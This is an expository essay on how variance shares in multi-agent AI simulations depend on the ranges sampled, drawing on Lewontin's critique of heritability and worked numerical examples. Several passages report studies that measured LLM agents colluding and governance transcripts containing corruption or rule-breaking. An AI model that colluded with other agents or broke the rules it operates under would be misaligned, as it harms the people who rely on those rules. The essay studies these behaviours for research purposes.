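# Why variance shares in alignment simulations depend on the ranges sampled

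## What these experiments vary and what a variance share is

A multi-agent simulation puts several AI agents into a game or an institution, lets them act for some number of rounds, and records an outcome, such as how often they cooperated or whether any of them broke the rules. The agents may be large language models (programs that generate text, used here to choose moves), reinforcement-learning programs that adjust their play in response to reward, or scripts that always make the same move. The experimenter changes one or more factors between runs and compares the outcomes. These studies often conclude that one factor matters more than another, and some support that ranking with variance shares. A factor's variance share is the fraction of the outcome's total variance that a statistical analysis assigns to it.

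A factor is anything the experiment varies on purpose, and its levels are the settings it takes. Most factors in this literature concern either agent objectives or game structure. Agent objectives are the goals that training or instructions lead the agents to pursue, including how far those goals differ from what the people they act for want. Game structure covers the payoffs, rules, information, network and institutions that the agents act within.

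Researchers vary agents' objectives in several ways. In *Interactive Alignment* (2026), a language model makes all the decisions in a simulated economy of 100 farms, and the treatments differ only in the initial constitution, the set of principles the agents start from. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) adds scripted agents, which put all their wealth into a public pool every round, to groups of language models, so that they make up 0, 10 or 20% of the group. Other studies swap one model for another, or add a line to the prompt that gives the agent a persona. These last two methods are imperfect, because two models differ in much more than their objectives and a persona line may not produce the objective it names. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), Han, Huynh and colleagues told five commercial models either that they were cooperative or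 that they were selfish, and had them play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting although both would do better if both cooperated. Two of the five models cooperated more when told they were selfish, at every payoff scale tested.

Among structural factors, *Social Catalysts* varies whether agents see each individual's contribution or only the group average, and whether they believe the game will end after ten rounds. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) comes close to crossing objectives with structure. Eight agents each decide whether to collude, the threshold for collusion is 2, 4, 6 or 8, and the agents run on either a baseline model or a version given one of two kinds of alignment training. At a threshold of 4, the collusion rate was 76.8% for the baseline, 57.1% after one kind of training and 35.7% after the other.

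### Dominance claims

A dominance claim is a statement that one factor matters more than another for an outcome. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026) make one about corruption in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*. They placed six models in three stylised systems of government, labelled communist, socialist and federal, and had a separate model judge the transcripts for rule-breaking. With gpt-5-mini, 87.5% of runs under the communist template contained a governance failure, against 30% under the socialist one. With claude-4-5-sonnet, the figures were 40% and 10%, and the federal template had the highest rate at 80%. They conclude that governance structure drives corruption more strongly than model identity does among models "below saturation". This excludes models such as qwen3.5-4b, which failed in every run under every template.

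They conclude from this ranking that alignment work that targets model behaviour in isolation "addresses the wrong variable", though they keep a place for interventions on capability. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Institutional AI*, using simulated markets in which firms choose how much to produce. Prohibiting collusion in the agents' prompts brought no reliable improvement, while enforced sanctions cut severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%. They would reframe alignment as designing institutions, rather than engineering preferences as it has usually meant. A laboratory or funder that accepted such claims in general would move people and money from training better-behaved models to designing rules, monitoring and penalties. If the claims hold only for the models and rules in the experiments, that move could leave the larger risk unaddressed.

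Some studies find the opposite ranking. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), sixteen agents search a grid together and learn from their neighbours in a network. An instruction to start from random positions raised their mean payoff by 9.44 points, while the choice among eight networks changed it by less than 3. The instruction addresses the agents' tactics, not their aims, so this result only loosely supports ranking "the agents" above "the game". Other results don't rank the two, though they can sound as if they do. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) reports that changing the rules alters collective outcomes even when preferences, payoff instructions and agent identities stay the same. This shows that structure matters, but objectives could still matter more.

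The spatial-learning study compares effects measured in points, while *Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes* (2026) relies on variance shares. In its analysis of variance across 60,425 simulations, the choice of governing policy accounts for 97% of what the paper calls between-factor variance, and the choice of "friction model", a part of the simulated environment, accounts for 3%. The paper describes this as its strongest scientific claim.

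### A worked example

Suppose an experiment varies whether the agents are aligned or misaligned and whether the rules are strong or weak. These are two factors with two levels each. A factorial design runs combinations of the factors' levels, in this case all four. The cooperation rates, in percent, might be as follows:

| | Strong rules | Weak rules | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 90 | 70 | 80 |
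| Misaligned | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Mean | 75 | 45 | 60 |

The grand mean is (90 + 70 + 60 + 20) / 4 = 60. A factor's main effect is how the outcome changes with that factor, averaged over the sampled levels of the other factors. The outcome averages 80 with aligned agents and 40 with misaligned agents, so the effect of objectives is ±20 around the grand mean. It averages 75 under strong rules and 45 under weak rules, so the effect of structure is ±15.

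If the two effects added up, aligned agents under strong rules would cooperate at 60 + 20 + 15 = 95. The interaction is the difference between the value in the table and this sum. Here it is 90 − 95 = −5, and in the other three cells it is +5, +5 and −5.

| Cell | Distance from 60 | Objectives | Structure | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, strong | +30 | +20 | +15 | −5 |
| Aligned, weak | +10 | +20 | −15 | +5 |
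| Misaligned, strong | 0 | −20 | +15 | +5 |
| Misaligned, weak | −40 | −20 | −15 | −5 |
| Mean of squares | 650 | 400 | 225 | 25 |

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. For the four cells it is (900 + 100 + 0 + 1600) / 4 = 650. Squaring and averaging the other columns in the same way gives 400, 225 and 25, which add up to exactly 650. They do so because the design is balanced: each level of one factor meets each level of the other equally often, so the cross-products between columns cancel. Analysis of variance is the name for this splitting of the total. Dividing by 650 gives the variance shares:

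- objectives: 400 / 650 = 61.5%
- structure: 225 / 650 = 34.6%
- interaction: 25 / 650 = 3.8%

An experimenter could conclude from these results that objectives matter more than structure, but the variance shares make the gap look wider than the raw effects do. Changing objectives from misaligned to aligned adds 40 points on average, and changing rules from weak to strong adds 30. The ratio of the effects is 1.33, but the ratio of their shares is 1.78, because each share is proportional to the square of the effect.

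An interaction can make a practical difference even when its share of the variance is small. Strong rules add 20 points when the agents are aligned and 40 when they are misaligned. With no interaction (additivity), they would add 30 in both cases.

In published experiments the interaction can be far larger. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, ran a two-by-two design on four-player climate-policy games. The agents either had a persona or did not, and either saw the payoff table or had to infer the incentives from a story. In the scenarios whose payoffs favour a "tragedy of the commons", where each player does well for itself at the expense of all, models with personas almost never reached that outcome, even when they saw the payoffs. Removing the personas while keeping the payoffs hidden did not produce it in any model. With the personas removed and the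 payoffs visible, the two Qwen models reached it 65 to 90% of the time, but the other models still did not. A table with 0 in three cells and 80 in the fourth is a simplified version of the Qwen result. Its grand mean is 20, the two main effects and the interaction are each plus or minus 20, and each of the three accounts for a third of the variance. Any other nonzero value in the fourth cell gives the same shares.

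### Replicate noise

The worked table has a single number in each cell, as if a repeated run would return the same result. But language models usually generate text partly at random, and simulations add random events of their own. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) writes the outcome as a function of the configuration and a random realisation, and runs each condition 30 times. Replicate noise, the variation among runs that share every setting, can be large. In one ungoverned game in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), groups of Sonnet 4.5 agents met the main success criteria in three of five runs with identical settings.

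The variance of all single runs equals the variance between the cell means plus the average variance within cells, which is the noise. Suppose repeated runs in each cell of the worked example have a standard deviation of 10 points, and so a variance of 100. The total rises from 650 to 750, and the shares become 53.3% for objectives, 30.0% for structure, 3.3% for the interaction and 13.3% for noise. Noise shrinks the other shares in the same proportion, so their order does not change. If an analyst first averages ten runs per cell, the noise variance falls from 100 to 10, and the shares return almost to their earlier values. Two correct reports on the same data can therefore give different percentages, depending on whether the runs were averaged first.

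The 97% in *Dynamic Governance* is a share of between-factor variance, which appears to leave out the spread among simulations with the same settings. That spread is considerable for a yes-or-no outcome. The best governed system in the study achieved its intended contact in 78.1% of cases, compared with 46.1% for an ungoverned control. If the two conditions count equally, this 32-point gap accounts for about 11% of the variance among single simulations (0.0256 out of 0.235), and the other 89% lies within the conditions. A policy can therefore account for nearly all of the between-factor variance and still leave most individual outcomes unpredicted. The reported shares of 97% and 3% also add up to 100%, so any interaction was either negligible or excluded from the denominator.

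Noise covers only what differs between runs of the same cell. A choice the experimenter never varies contributes nothing to the noise or to any share, however strongly it affects the outcome. Ye and colleagues found that rewriting the same persona from a plain to a descriptive format reduced cooperation between two GPT-5.2 agents from 98.2% to 23.0%. A study that used only one of the formats would have shown no variance from this source.

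### The general formula

For an outcome Y and a factor X, the main-effect share is

Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y).

E[Y | X] is the average outcome with X held at one level, taken over the replicate runs and the sampled levels of all the other factors, with each level weighted as in the design. The numerator is the variance of these averages across the levels of X, again using the design's weights. The denominator is the variance of the outcome over the whole experiment. In the worked example, the averages for the two objectives are 80 and 40, so their variance is 400, and 400 / 650 gives the earlier figure of 61.5%. Both the numerator and the denominator depend on which levels the experimenter sampled and how they were weighted.

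Qian and Mahdi (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences*, also interpret the numerator as the expected reduction in variance from fixing X. In the worked example, the cells with objectives fixed at "aligned" are 90 and 70, with a variance of 100. The cells with objectives fixed at "misaligned" are 60 and 20, with a variance of 400. The average of these variances is 250, which is 400 less than the total variance of 650, and this reduction equals the numerator.

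Han and colleagues apply the formula on a larger scale in their prisoner's dilemma study. They crossed five models, ten payoff scales, five prompt languages and four pairings of personas, with ten replicates of each combination, for a total of 10,000 ten-round games. They then decomposed the variance of 250 cell means, one for each combination of model, language and payoff scale. The five models cooperated at average rates of 41.5, 60.6, 75.1, 43.5 and 71.3%. Dividing the variance of these five rates (about 192) by the variance of all 250 cell means (about 422) gives the published share for model identity.

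| Term | Share of variance (%) |
|---|---|
| Model | 45.4 |
| Language | 1.5 |
| Payoff scale | 5.8 |
| Model × language | 17.0 |
| Model × scale | 17.9 |
| Language × scale | 3.6 |
| Residual | 8.7 |

Averaging 40 games per cell removes most of the replicate noise before the decomposition. The analysis has no separate term for the three-way interaction, so that interaction makes up most of the residual.

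Han and colleagues summarize their result as "model individuality dominates the game", but that summary depends on how the factors are defined. The payoff scale, which accounts for 5.8% of the variance, multiplies every payoff by the same constant. In standard game theory this leaves the incentives unchanged, so the 5.8% does not estimate the effect of different rules or a different game. The table has no row for persona, the closest thing in the design to an instructed objective, because the cell means average over it. Qwen3 235B-A22B cooperated 7.2% of the time under the cooperative persona and 79.8% under the selfish one, but the decomposition uses only its average of 43.5%.

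Geneticists were computing shares of this form long before anyone simulated AI agents. Broad-sense heritability is the variance in a trait associated with genetic differences between individuals, divided by the trait's total variance in a population. Here X is genotype, an organism's genetic make-up, and Y is the trait. The geneticist Richard Lewontin criticised this quantity in 1974 as a guide to causes.

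## Lewontin's argument about heritability and the replies to it

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, Lewontin (2006) attacked heritability, a statistic that had been at the centre of a political dispute for five years. Breeders had used it to predict how well a breeding plan would work, and behaviour geneticists later adopted it as a measure of how far genes determine the differences among people. In 1969 the educational psychologist Arthur Jensen published an article on how much society could boost IQ and school achievement. He took the heritability of IQ to be about 80% and concluded that the gap between the average scores of black and white Americans was largely genetic.

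*Diversity and its causes* (Shen and Feldman, 2022) recounts Lewontin's first answer, from 1970, that heritability within a population has no bearing on why two populations differ. Suppose two plant populations differ genetically, but each is so inbred that it contains no genetic variation. All the variation within each population is environmental, so heritability is zero, yet the difference between their averages can be entirely genetic. Conversely, if all the variation within each population is genetic, heritability is 100%, but the averages may still differ only because the populations grew in different conditions.

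In the 1974 paper, Lewontin argues more generally against the belief that we can infer from a trait's heritability how well an intervention could change it. He calls this belief the "chief programmatic fallacy". A trait can have a heritability of 1.0 in some population and still change completely after a simple change in the environment. This is why the inherited disorders known as inborn errors of metabolism can be treated.

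The statistician R. A. Fisher had warned against a related mistake in 1918, in his founding paper on the analysis of variance. Bourrat (2022) points out in *Unifying heritability in evolutionary theory* that Fisher wanted people to avoid "loose phrases about the 'percentage of causation'" because they blur the distinction between an individual and a population. Variance describes a population, so a heritability of 80% does not mean that genes produced 80% of anybody's height or IQ.

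### Causes that work together

Lewontin begins by distinguishing the question of which cause produced an effect from the question of how to divide up causes that act jointly. A doctor faces the first question when a patient's disorder could come from either two copies of a rare harmful gene or an ordinary mix of genes with small effects, acting together with the environment. In principle each patient belongs to one group or the other, and the answer may change both the treatment and the estimated risk to future children. Height raises the second question. Everyone develops from their genes in some sequence of environments, so people's heights can't be sorted into a genetic group and an environmental group.

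Lewontin thinks this second question has no quantitative answer for an individual case. He gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can fairly measure their contributions by counting the bricks each has laid. But when one man only prepares the mortar and his partner sets the bricks in it, comparing the two volumes to see who did more would be absurd. It would be just as absurd to ask how many inches of a plant's height came from fertilizer and how many from water.

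In a simulation, an experimenter can sort failed runs into those where the software crashed and those where an agent broke a rule, since these are alternatives. But an agent defects because of both its objectives and the payoffs it faces, so the experimenter cannot attribute a fraction of the defection to the payoffs alone.

### The linear model

Researchers who cannot divide up an individual's height divide up its deviation from the average instead. Lewontin writes the model behind this as

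Y − m = (G − m) + (E − m) + GE + e.

Y is the individual's score and m is the population mean. G is the average score of everyone with the same genotype, and E is the average score of everyone in the same environment. GE is the interaction, and e is whatever is left over for the individual. Without e, this is the equation used in the previous section's worked example.

Lewontin calls this equation a tautology. GE and e are defined as remainders, so the two sides are equal whatever the data. The terms are also all in units of phenotype, the trait as it turns out in the organism. E is the average score of the organisms that experienced a given environment, not a physical measurement such as temperature or amount of fertilizer. A causal claim that could turn out to be false would need a function that links the deviation to the actual environment, such as E − m = f(T − m_T), where T is the temperature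 and m_T is its mean. It would also need a function for the interaction, with the genotype and the temperature each on its own scale.

Because the model lacks these functions, it cannot show why a variance term is small. The environmental term may be small because the environments hardly differed, or because they differed a great deal and the organisms didn't respond. The genetic term may be small because genes have little influence on the trait, or because everyone in the population carries the same versions of the genes that matter. Someone planning an intervention needs to know which explanation is true, because a new environment might have a large effect if the existing ones hardly differed.

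The designer of a simulation is in a better position than a geneticist who studies humans, because she knows which rules she tried. A reader who sees only the variance shares doesn't know this, and could take the small share for payoff scale in Han and colleagues' study as evidence that incentives barely matter.

### Why the result is local

G is an average over the environments in the population, and E is an average over its genotypes, both weighted by frequency. When the mix of environments or genotypes changes, these averages can change, and the variance shares change with them. Lewontin therefore describes the model as a local analysis. Its result holds for one population at one time and place, and in general it doesn't describe how genes or environments act.

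In a natural population, the variance shares reflect how phenotype depends on genotype and environment, and also how common each genotype is, which results from a long history of selection, mutation, migration and breeding. They also depend on the range of environments, which can change very fast for humans, and on whether some genotypes end up in particular environments more often than others. Lewontin gives the example of a gene that affects skin colour. If employers discriminate by skin colour, people with some versions of the gene will earn less, and "economic success" will be heritable in the model.

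Philosophers still argue about how to count such cases. Lynch and Bourrat (2017), in *Interpreting Heritability Causally*, discuss a well-known thought experiment in which a nation refuses to send red-haired children to school, so genes for red hair become associated with low reading scores. When genotype and environment are associated in this way, the trait's variance is V_G + V_E + 2Cov(G, E), and we have to decide where to count the covariance term. They assign it to the genes whenever the association starts with the individual's own genotype, as it does for red hair. They think this seems less strange if "genetic" isn't taken to mean "unchangeable". Sesardic (2003), in *Heritability and indirect causation*, also defends heritability against objections based on genetic effects that pass through the environment, and says these objections rest on serious misconceptions about the methods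 of behaviour genetics.

A balanced factorial design avoids this problem for the assigned factors, but the variance shares still depend on the mix. Shen and Feldman ask which distribution of genotypes and environments should be canonical: a uniform distribution, one that suits the researcher's interests, or the one that history produced. A design with equal cells uses a uniform distribution, but only over the levels the experimenter chose.

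### What the reaction norms show about ranges

Lewontin preferred to study the norm of reaction, a table or graph that gives the phenotype for every combination of genotype and environment. It is a response surface, meaning it gives the outcome as a function of all the factors. He drew eight hypothetical cases, labelled 1a to 1h, with phenotype on the vertical axis, an environmental variable such as temperature on the horizontal axis, and one line for each genotype. In every case the phenotype responds to both genotype and environment, so both are causes in any usual sense.

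| Figure | The lines | Whole range, genotypes equally common | Part of the range, or an uneven mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | G1 rises gently, G2 falls steeply, and they cross | G1 is better on average; phenotype falls as temperature rises | Environments near the middle hide the genotype effect; an excess of G1 hides the environmental effect |
| 1b | Both rise, and they cross | Environmental effect and strong interaction, but no average genotype effect | At mostly low temperatures, G1 is always ahead and the interaction is very small |
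| 1c | The slopes cancel out, with G1 higher overall | Genotype effect, but no average environmental effect | If either genotype predominates, a strong environmental effect appears |
| 1d | The slopes cancel out, and neither line is higher overall | No average effect of either factor | Effects of both can appear |
| 1e | Two parabolas with different optimum temperatures | No average effect of either factor, but strong interaction | On one side of the crossing point, both effects are large and the interaction nearly vanishes |
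| 1f | Close together and almost flat in the middle, but not outside it | Both factors matter, mostly outside the middle | In the middle, neither seems to matter |
| 1g | Nearly parallel | Effects nearly add up | Differences between genotypes stay roughly the same |
| 1h | Parallel | Effects add up exactly | Differences between genotypes stay the same |

Figure 1b is the clearest example of a ranking that depends on the range of temperatures sampled. Over all temperatures, neither genotype has an advantage. A researcher whose population lives mostly in the cold would find G1 consistently superior, and the analysis of variance would show a large genetic component and hardly any interaction. The arithmetic would be correct for that population but would misrepresent how the two genotypes respond to temperature in general.

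The error is harder to detect in figure 1e. The curves are typical of enzyme activity, which peaks at some temperature and falls off on either side. If the sampled temperatures lie mainly on one side of the crossing point, the interaction is close to zero, and the researcher can't tell from the analysis that the ranking of the genotypes reverses on the other side.

Figure 1f shows canalisation, in which development is insensitive to both genes and environment within a certain zone. According to Lewontin, this zone corresponds to the environments most common in the species' history, and much more variation appears in new ones. A study confined to ordinary conditions could therefore find that neither factor matters much, even though both would matter a great deal under unusual conditions. The same could happen in a simulation that tests only situations its models handle routinely.

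Lewontin thinks the usual statistical allowance for differences between a sample and the whole doesn't apply to the environments of a natural population. Ordinary sampling theory assumes that the researcher tried to draw a representative sample from the universe of interest, but nobody drew those environments from the set of possible ones. The allowance doesn't apply to an experimenter's choice of levels either. Running each cell a thousand times would reduce the replicate noise, but the experiment would still cover only the rules that somebody thought of including.

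### Why fixing a factor can raise the variance

Lewontin says it is wrong to explain genetic variance as the variation that would remain if everyone had the same environment, as people sometimes do, and he cites Jensen for a version of this explanation. In figure 1a, suppose the two genotypes are about equally common and most environments lie near the middle, where the lines are close together. If we then give every organism the same environment, well to the right, the total variance can go up because the lines are much further apart there. It can also go up if we make every organism a G2, because G2 responds more strongly to temperature.

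The simplified Qwen table from the previous section behaves the same way. The value is 80 in the cell with no persona and visible payoffs, and 0 in the other three, so the variance is 1,200. If the experimenter removes all personas, the remaining cells are 0 and 80, and the variance rises to 1,600. If she gives every agent a persona, both remaining cells are 0 and the variance falls to 0. The main-effect share for persona reflects only the average reduction in variance across these two choices, so it would mislead anyone who used it to predict the result of either one.

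Lewontin says that predicting this would require knowing the reaction norms, the current distributions of genotypes and environments, and which genotypes or environments we were going to fix or eliminate. He also draws the stronger conclusion that the apparent separation of causes is "a pure illusion", because the amount of environmental variance depends on which genotypes are present and the amount of genetic variance depends on which environments are present.

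### Additivity and how people come to assume it

Lewontin allows one exception, additivity, in which the lines are parallel. The difference between two genotypes is then the same in every environment, so a researcher can measure it in one environment and rely on it in the others. He thinks people assume additivity so often because they need it, and he answers four arguments for it.

Lewontin calls it a prejudice to expect that main effects will explain most of what happens and that interactions will be minor. He thinks this expectation lies behind the view that additivity is the simplest hypothesis, which Occam's razor favours until there is evidence against it. Dynamic systems tend to show large main effects early on, but interactions dominate as the systems approach equilibrium. Additive genetic variance follows this pattern under selection, though he admits that it isn't clear how the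 point applies to genotype and environment.

Another defence treats additivity as a first approximation, like the first-order terms of a Taylor series, which replace a curve with a straight line near a chosen point. Lewontin finds this self-defeating because the approximation is good only near that point, so anyone who justifies an additive model this way concedes that its results are local.

A small interaction in an analysis of variance does not establish that additivity holds, because an analysis over a restricted range usually underestimates the interaction over the whole range, as figure 1e illustrates.

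Finally, people may assume additivity because it suits a conclusion they already hold. Lewontin took figure 1g from Jensen, who drew it as the hypothetical reaction norm for IQ. Its lines keep the same order in every environment and spread apart as the environment gets richer. If the figure were right, better schools would increase the genetic variance without changing the ranking of genotypes. Lewontin says there is "not a scintilla of evidence" for such a picture.

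Lewontin's evidence came from plants and flies. Dobzhansky and Spassky had measured larval survival in the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* at 16.5, 21 and 25.5 °C. They took fourth chromosomes from a natural population and bred flies with two identical copies of each one, so they could test the same genotype at all three temperatures. A few genotypes did badly at every temperature. Most did better at some temperatures than at others, and many of the lines plotting survival against temperature crossed. Classic experiments on plants also showed considerable non-additivity between genotype and environment. According to Shen and Feldman, Lewontin and his student Anand Gupta later found that temperature affected bristle number differently in different fly strains.

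Experiments on flies and plants cannot establish what is true of human IQ. Lewontin says that nobody can measure human reaction norms for complex traits, because nobody can raise the same person twice. This obstacle is much smaller in simulations, because an experimenter can run the same model under any number of rules. Every factorial experiment therefore measures part of the response surface directly.

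Lewontin says that under additivity the distributions of genotypes and environments become irrelevant. *Heritability and Genetic Causation* (Oftedal, 2005) similarly says that heritability estimates are then no longer merely local. This is true of the effects, but not of the variance shares. Suppose the lines are straight and parallel, and one population experiences twice as wide a spread of temperatures as another. Its environmental variance is four times as large. If the genetic variance is the same in both, heritability is lower in the population with the wider spread, even though every genotype responds to temperature in the same way. Additivity lets a researcher carry a difference in outcomes from one setting to another, but to carry over the percentages she also needs the spread of each factor to stay in proportion.

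Lewontin accepts two uses of analysis of variance in human genetics. It can help predict how fast selection will change the genetic make-up of a population, and it can sometimes help reconstruct how selection acted in the past. Both uses require splitting the genetic variance further into additive and non-additive parts. He considers neither pressing, because human culture changes so much faster than human genes. He says the simple split into genetic and environmental components "has no use at all", and advises his colleagues to stop looking for better ways of estimating useless quantities.

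### Whether a local share can still be causal

A later paper that Bourrat co-wrote sorts Lewontin's objections into problems of interaction, locality and tautology. It describes the current consensus among philosophers of biology as the sceptical view that heritability has minimal causal implications. The dissenters mostly accept that heritability is local but deny that this stops it from being causal.

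Neven Sesardic made this reply in 1993, in a paper that Oftedal examines in detail. Sesardic argues that a genotypic difference can count as a cause if it affects the phenotype in the environments people actually live in, even if it would not do so in every possible environment. Egeland (2023), in *Heritability and Etiology*, argues that it would be irrational to conclude that we cannot know sugar consumption causes diabetes just because nobody has studied its effects under all environmental conditions. Bourrat (2019), in *Heritability, causal influence and locality*, extends the point to psychology, where one large project suggested that fewer than 40% of findings replicate. Some of the failures may come from relationships that are real but sensitive to background conditions. He argues that if such sensitivity ruled out causation, most causal claims outside fundamental physics would have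 to be abandoned.

I think these examples succeed against the claim that a local analysis can never be causal, but

 they don't rescue the inference he cared about most. Knowing that genes make a difference in present conditions doesn't tell us what would happen in new ones.

Oftedal suggests that the two sides mean different things by causation. She adapts the philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes. When someone presses a key and the cursor moves, the key press is the triggering cause. The wiring and the software are structuring causes, which we normally treat as background although the cursor would not move without them. Heritability analysis treats genetic differences as triggers and takes the background as given. Sesardic accepts holding that background fixed, whereas Lewontin asks what happens when it changes. In a simulation, the sampled factors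 are the triggers, and the background includes everything the experimenter held constant. In most studies, that includes the persona format, whose effect Ye and colleagues measured.

Bourrat treats the distinction between causal and non-causal as a matter of degree. He starts from the interventionist account of causation, on which C causes O if an ideal intervention on C, one that changes nothing else at the time, can change O. A relationship that meets this minimal condition can still have low invariance, meaning that it holds for only some values of C, or low stability, meaning that it breaks down when background conditions change. For example, if sunlight raises the risk of skin cancer by the same rule over a wide range of exposures, the relationship is highly invariant. If the rule also holds whatever people eat, the relationship is stable with respect to diet.

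This gives a more exact account of locality. Bourrat imagines four genotypes, of which only the fourth raises the risk of skin cancer. In a population without the fourth genotype, the heritability of the disease is zero. If the fourth genotype replaces the first, heritability becomes positive because the sampled distribution has changed, although no gene has changed its effect. In other cases, two populations differ because the relationship itself has low invariance or low stability. Bourrat concludes that a causal reading is legitimate if it comes with information about the population and the background. He also says his account in many regards vindicates Lewontin's advice to think in terms of reaction norms.

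Egeland does not commit to any theory of causation. He argues that a heritability above zero makes it more likely that genetic differences cause differences in the trait, because the relationship then has three features typical of causal ones: association, manipulability and counterfactual dependence. The association is clear. For the other two, he relies on the model's definition of phenotypic variance as a linear function of genetic variance, which implies that changing one should change the other. This looks vulnerable to Lewontin's complaint about tautology, since a definition cannot show what an intervention would do. The argument works better for simulations than for the twin studies Egeland has in mind, because in a simulation the experimenter changes the factor and observes the result.

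He also objects that we can know that something is a cause without knowing its mechanism. A third copy of chromosome 21 lowers IQ, though much of the mechanism is unknown. This is correct, and Lewontin did later ask for a molecular account of how genes act. But the 1974 argument doesn't depend on one. The reaction norm Lewontin recommends there is only a record of which phenotype goes with which combination of genotype and environment, and a researcher could compile it without knowing the mechanism.

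Tal (2009), in *From heritability to probability*, goes further than the others by drawing conclusions about individuals. Tal asks how much of a person's deviation from the mean comes from their genetic deviation. If the trait is normally distributed, and genes and environment neither interact nor correlate, heritability fixes the probability that the genes had the greater effect. If "greater effect" means the larger absolute deviation, this probability is (2/π) arctan √(h/(1 − h)) for a randomly chosen person, where h is the heritability. A heritability of 0.8 gives about 0.70. The result is informative, but it assumes there are none of the interactions that worried Lewontin.

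### How far a local result carries

If local shares are causal, the practical question is how far conditions can change before the shares can no longer be trusted. Sesardic thinks that additivity isn't needed when the change is small, because the less a new population differs from the old one, the more reasonable it is to expect a similar heritability. Oftedal doubts that anyone can judge how large the difference is. Families in the same socioeconomic group may provide different environments for the development of IQ, and a difference that looks small may have a large effect.

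Sesardic also holds that additivity is fairly common. Oftedal finds that Sesardic offers no direct evidence for this in complex behavioural traits, and mostly cites authors who report that interactions are hard to find. Egeland adds that many reported interactions between genes and environment have failed to replicate, and that studies have found high heritability for general intelligence in several countries and continents. He notes an exception in the United States, where the heritability of cognitive ability depends on socioeconomic status. This pattern hasn't replicated in other Western countries, so even the interaction seems to be local. Egeland is right that generalizability is an empirical question, but whoever makes the general claim still has to test it.

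### Effects and measured factors

Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticises Lewontin from another direction. He thinks Lewontin's examples blur the difference between an effect in the analysis of variance and a measurable factor. In one example, from 1982, Lewontin plants two inbred plant varieties in soils from several locations and calls the gap between the varieties entirely genetic. From the drawing, Taylor estimates heights of 4, 7, 2 and 1 for one variety in the four soils and 3, 3, 1 and 1 for the other, so the gap ranges from 0 to 4. Location accounts for 69% of the variance, and variety and the interaction for 15% each. The analysis doesn't identify any genetic or environmental factors, and Taylor says we can infer at most that some combination of them is associated with the gaps.

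He has a similar complaint about the reaction norms, which put a single continuous variable such as temperature on the horizontal axis. This makes it look easy to go from knowing that location matters to knowing which of its properties matters. A geneticist who works with flies can vary the temperature, but someone who studies families or schools usually has only a label for the environment and doesn't know which of its many properties made the difference.

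Many factors in AI simulations are labels of this kind. Each governance template in Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru's study bundles several rules, and a model's name stands for all the effects of its training. A designer can infer from a large share for such a factor that something in the bundle matters, but she would have to vary the rules one at a time, or in planned combinations, to find out what to change.

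### Which conclusions survive

Lewontin was right in his main conclusion that a variance share from one population doesn't establish a general ranking of causes or show how well an intervention would work. Bourrat and Oftedal both defend a causal reading of heritability but accept these limits. Oftedal writes that without firm evidence of additivity, heritability cannot measure how effective a social policy would be, and Bourrat agrees that applying one population's value to another is generally unwarranted.

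Lewontin's claim that the simple analysis has no use is much more doubtful. Sesardic points to cancer research, where the analysis can help identify factors for further study, and Oftedal accepts this because such a search is less ambitious than setting policy. She suspects that Lewontin was thinking of IQ and might have agreed. Bourrat cites the success of heritability estimates in breeding programmes. This objection is weaker, since breeders rely mainly on the additive part of the genetic variance, and Lewontin had already accepted that kind of analysis for predicting selection. The cancer example is also closer to AI simulations, where a large variance share can be a good reason to study a factor next.

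So "governance structure mattered more than model identity" can be a sound causal statement about the templates and models in an experiment. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru go further and infer from their ranking what alignment work should target. They compare failure rates rather than variance shares, but they make the kind of inference Lewontin objected to. They reason from how much the outcome varied across existing models to how much it would change if someone built a better one.

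## Deciding what "matters more" means in a simulation

The heritability debate carries over to simulations because most of its terms have a direct counterpart.

| Heritability study | Simulation |
|---|---|
| Genotype | Agent objectives |
| Environment | Game structure |
| Phenotype | Outcome, such as the cooperation rate |
| Natural population | Experimental grid: the combinations the experimenter ran, with their weights |
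| Norm of reaction | Response surface |
| Individual deviation (e) | Replicate noise |
| Heritability | Variance share of objectives |

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham et al., 2026) reports an experiment that fits this mapping well. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p. The experiment tested five commercial models at 11 values of p from 0 to 1, and each game had copies of a single model in all six seats. The model stands in for objectives, p belongs to the game structure, and the amount contributed is the outcome.

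### Where the analogy breaks

Since the experimenters ran every model at every risk, they have a measured reaction norm for each model, which Lewontin thought impossible to obtain for complex human traits. Four of the five lines are almost flat because those models contributed about 20 units per player, an equal share of the target, at every risk above zero. Huynh and colleagues can also compare the lines with a theoretical optimum, which a geneticist doesn't have for the height of a plant. A player in a group that contributes nothing expects to keep 40(1 − p), and a player who pays an equal share into a successful pool keeps 20. The two are equal at p = 1/2, so the best policy for the group is to contribute nothing below that risk and exactly 120 above it.

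Comparing results across several games can also correct a misreading of one. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) ran 41 models through the same six games. Some small models looked generous in a collective-risk game, contributing 8.7 to 9.8 units per round when a fair share was 1.25. But the same models took 9.5 to 10 units from a common resource in another game, so they may simply choose large numbers whatever the game.

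Crossing the factors removes the correlation between genotype and environment that troubled Lewontin, but a model and its environment can still be correlated inside the cells. When all six seats hold the same model, changing the model changes both the agent and its partners, which are part of its environment. Han and colleagues also never paired two different models, so their share for model identity includes this partner effect. Huynh and colleagues separated the model's own effect from its partners' effect in another 1,000 games, where one model played with five scripted partners that either contributed a fixed 0, 2 or 4 units or copied the group.

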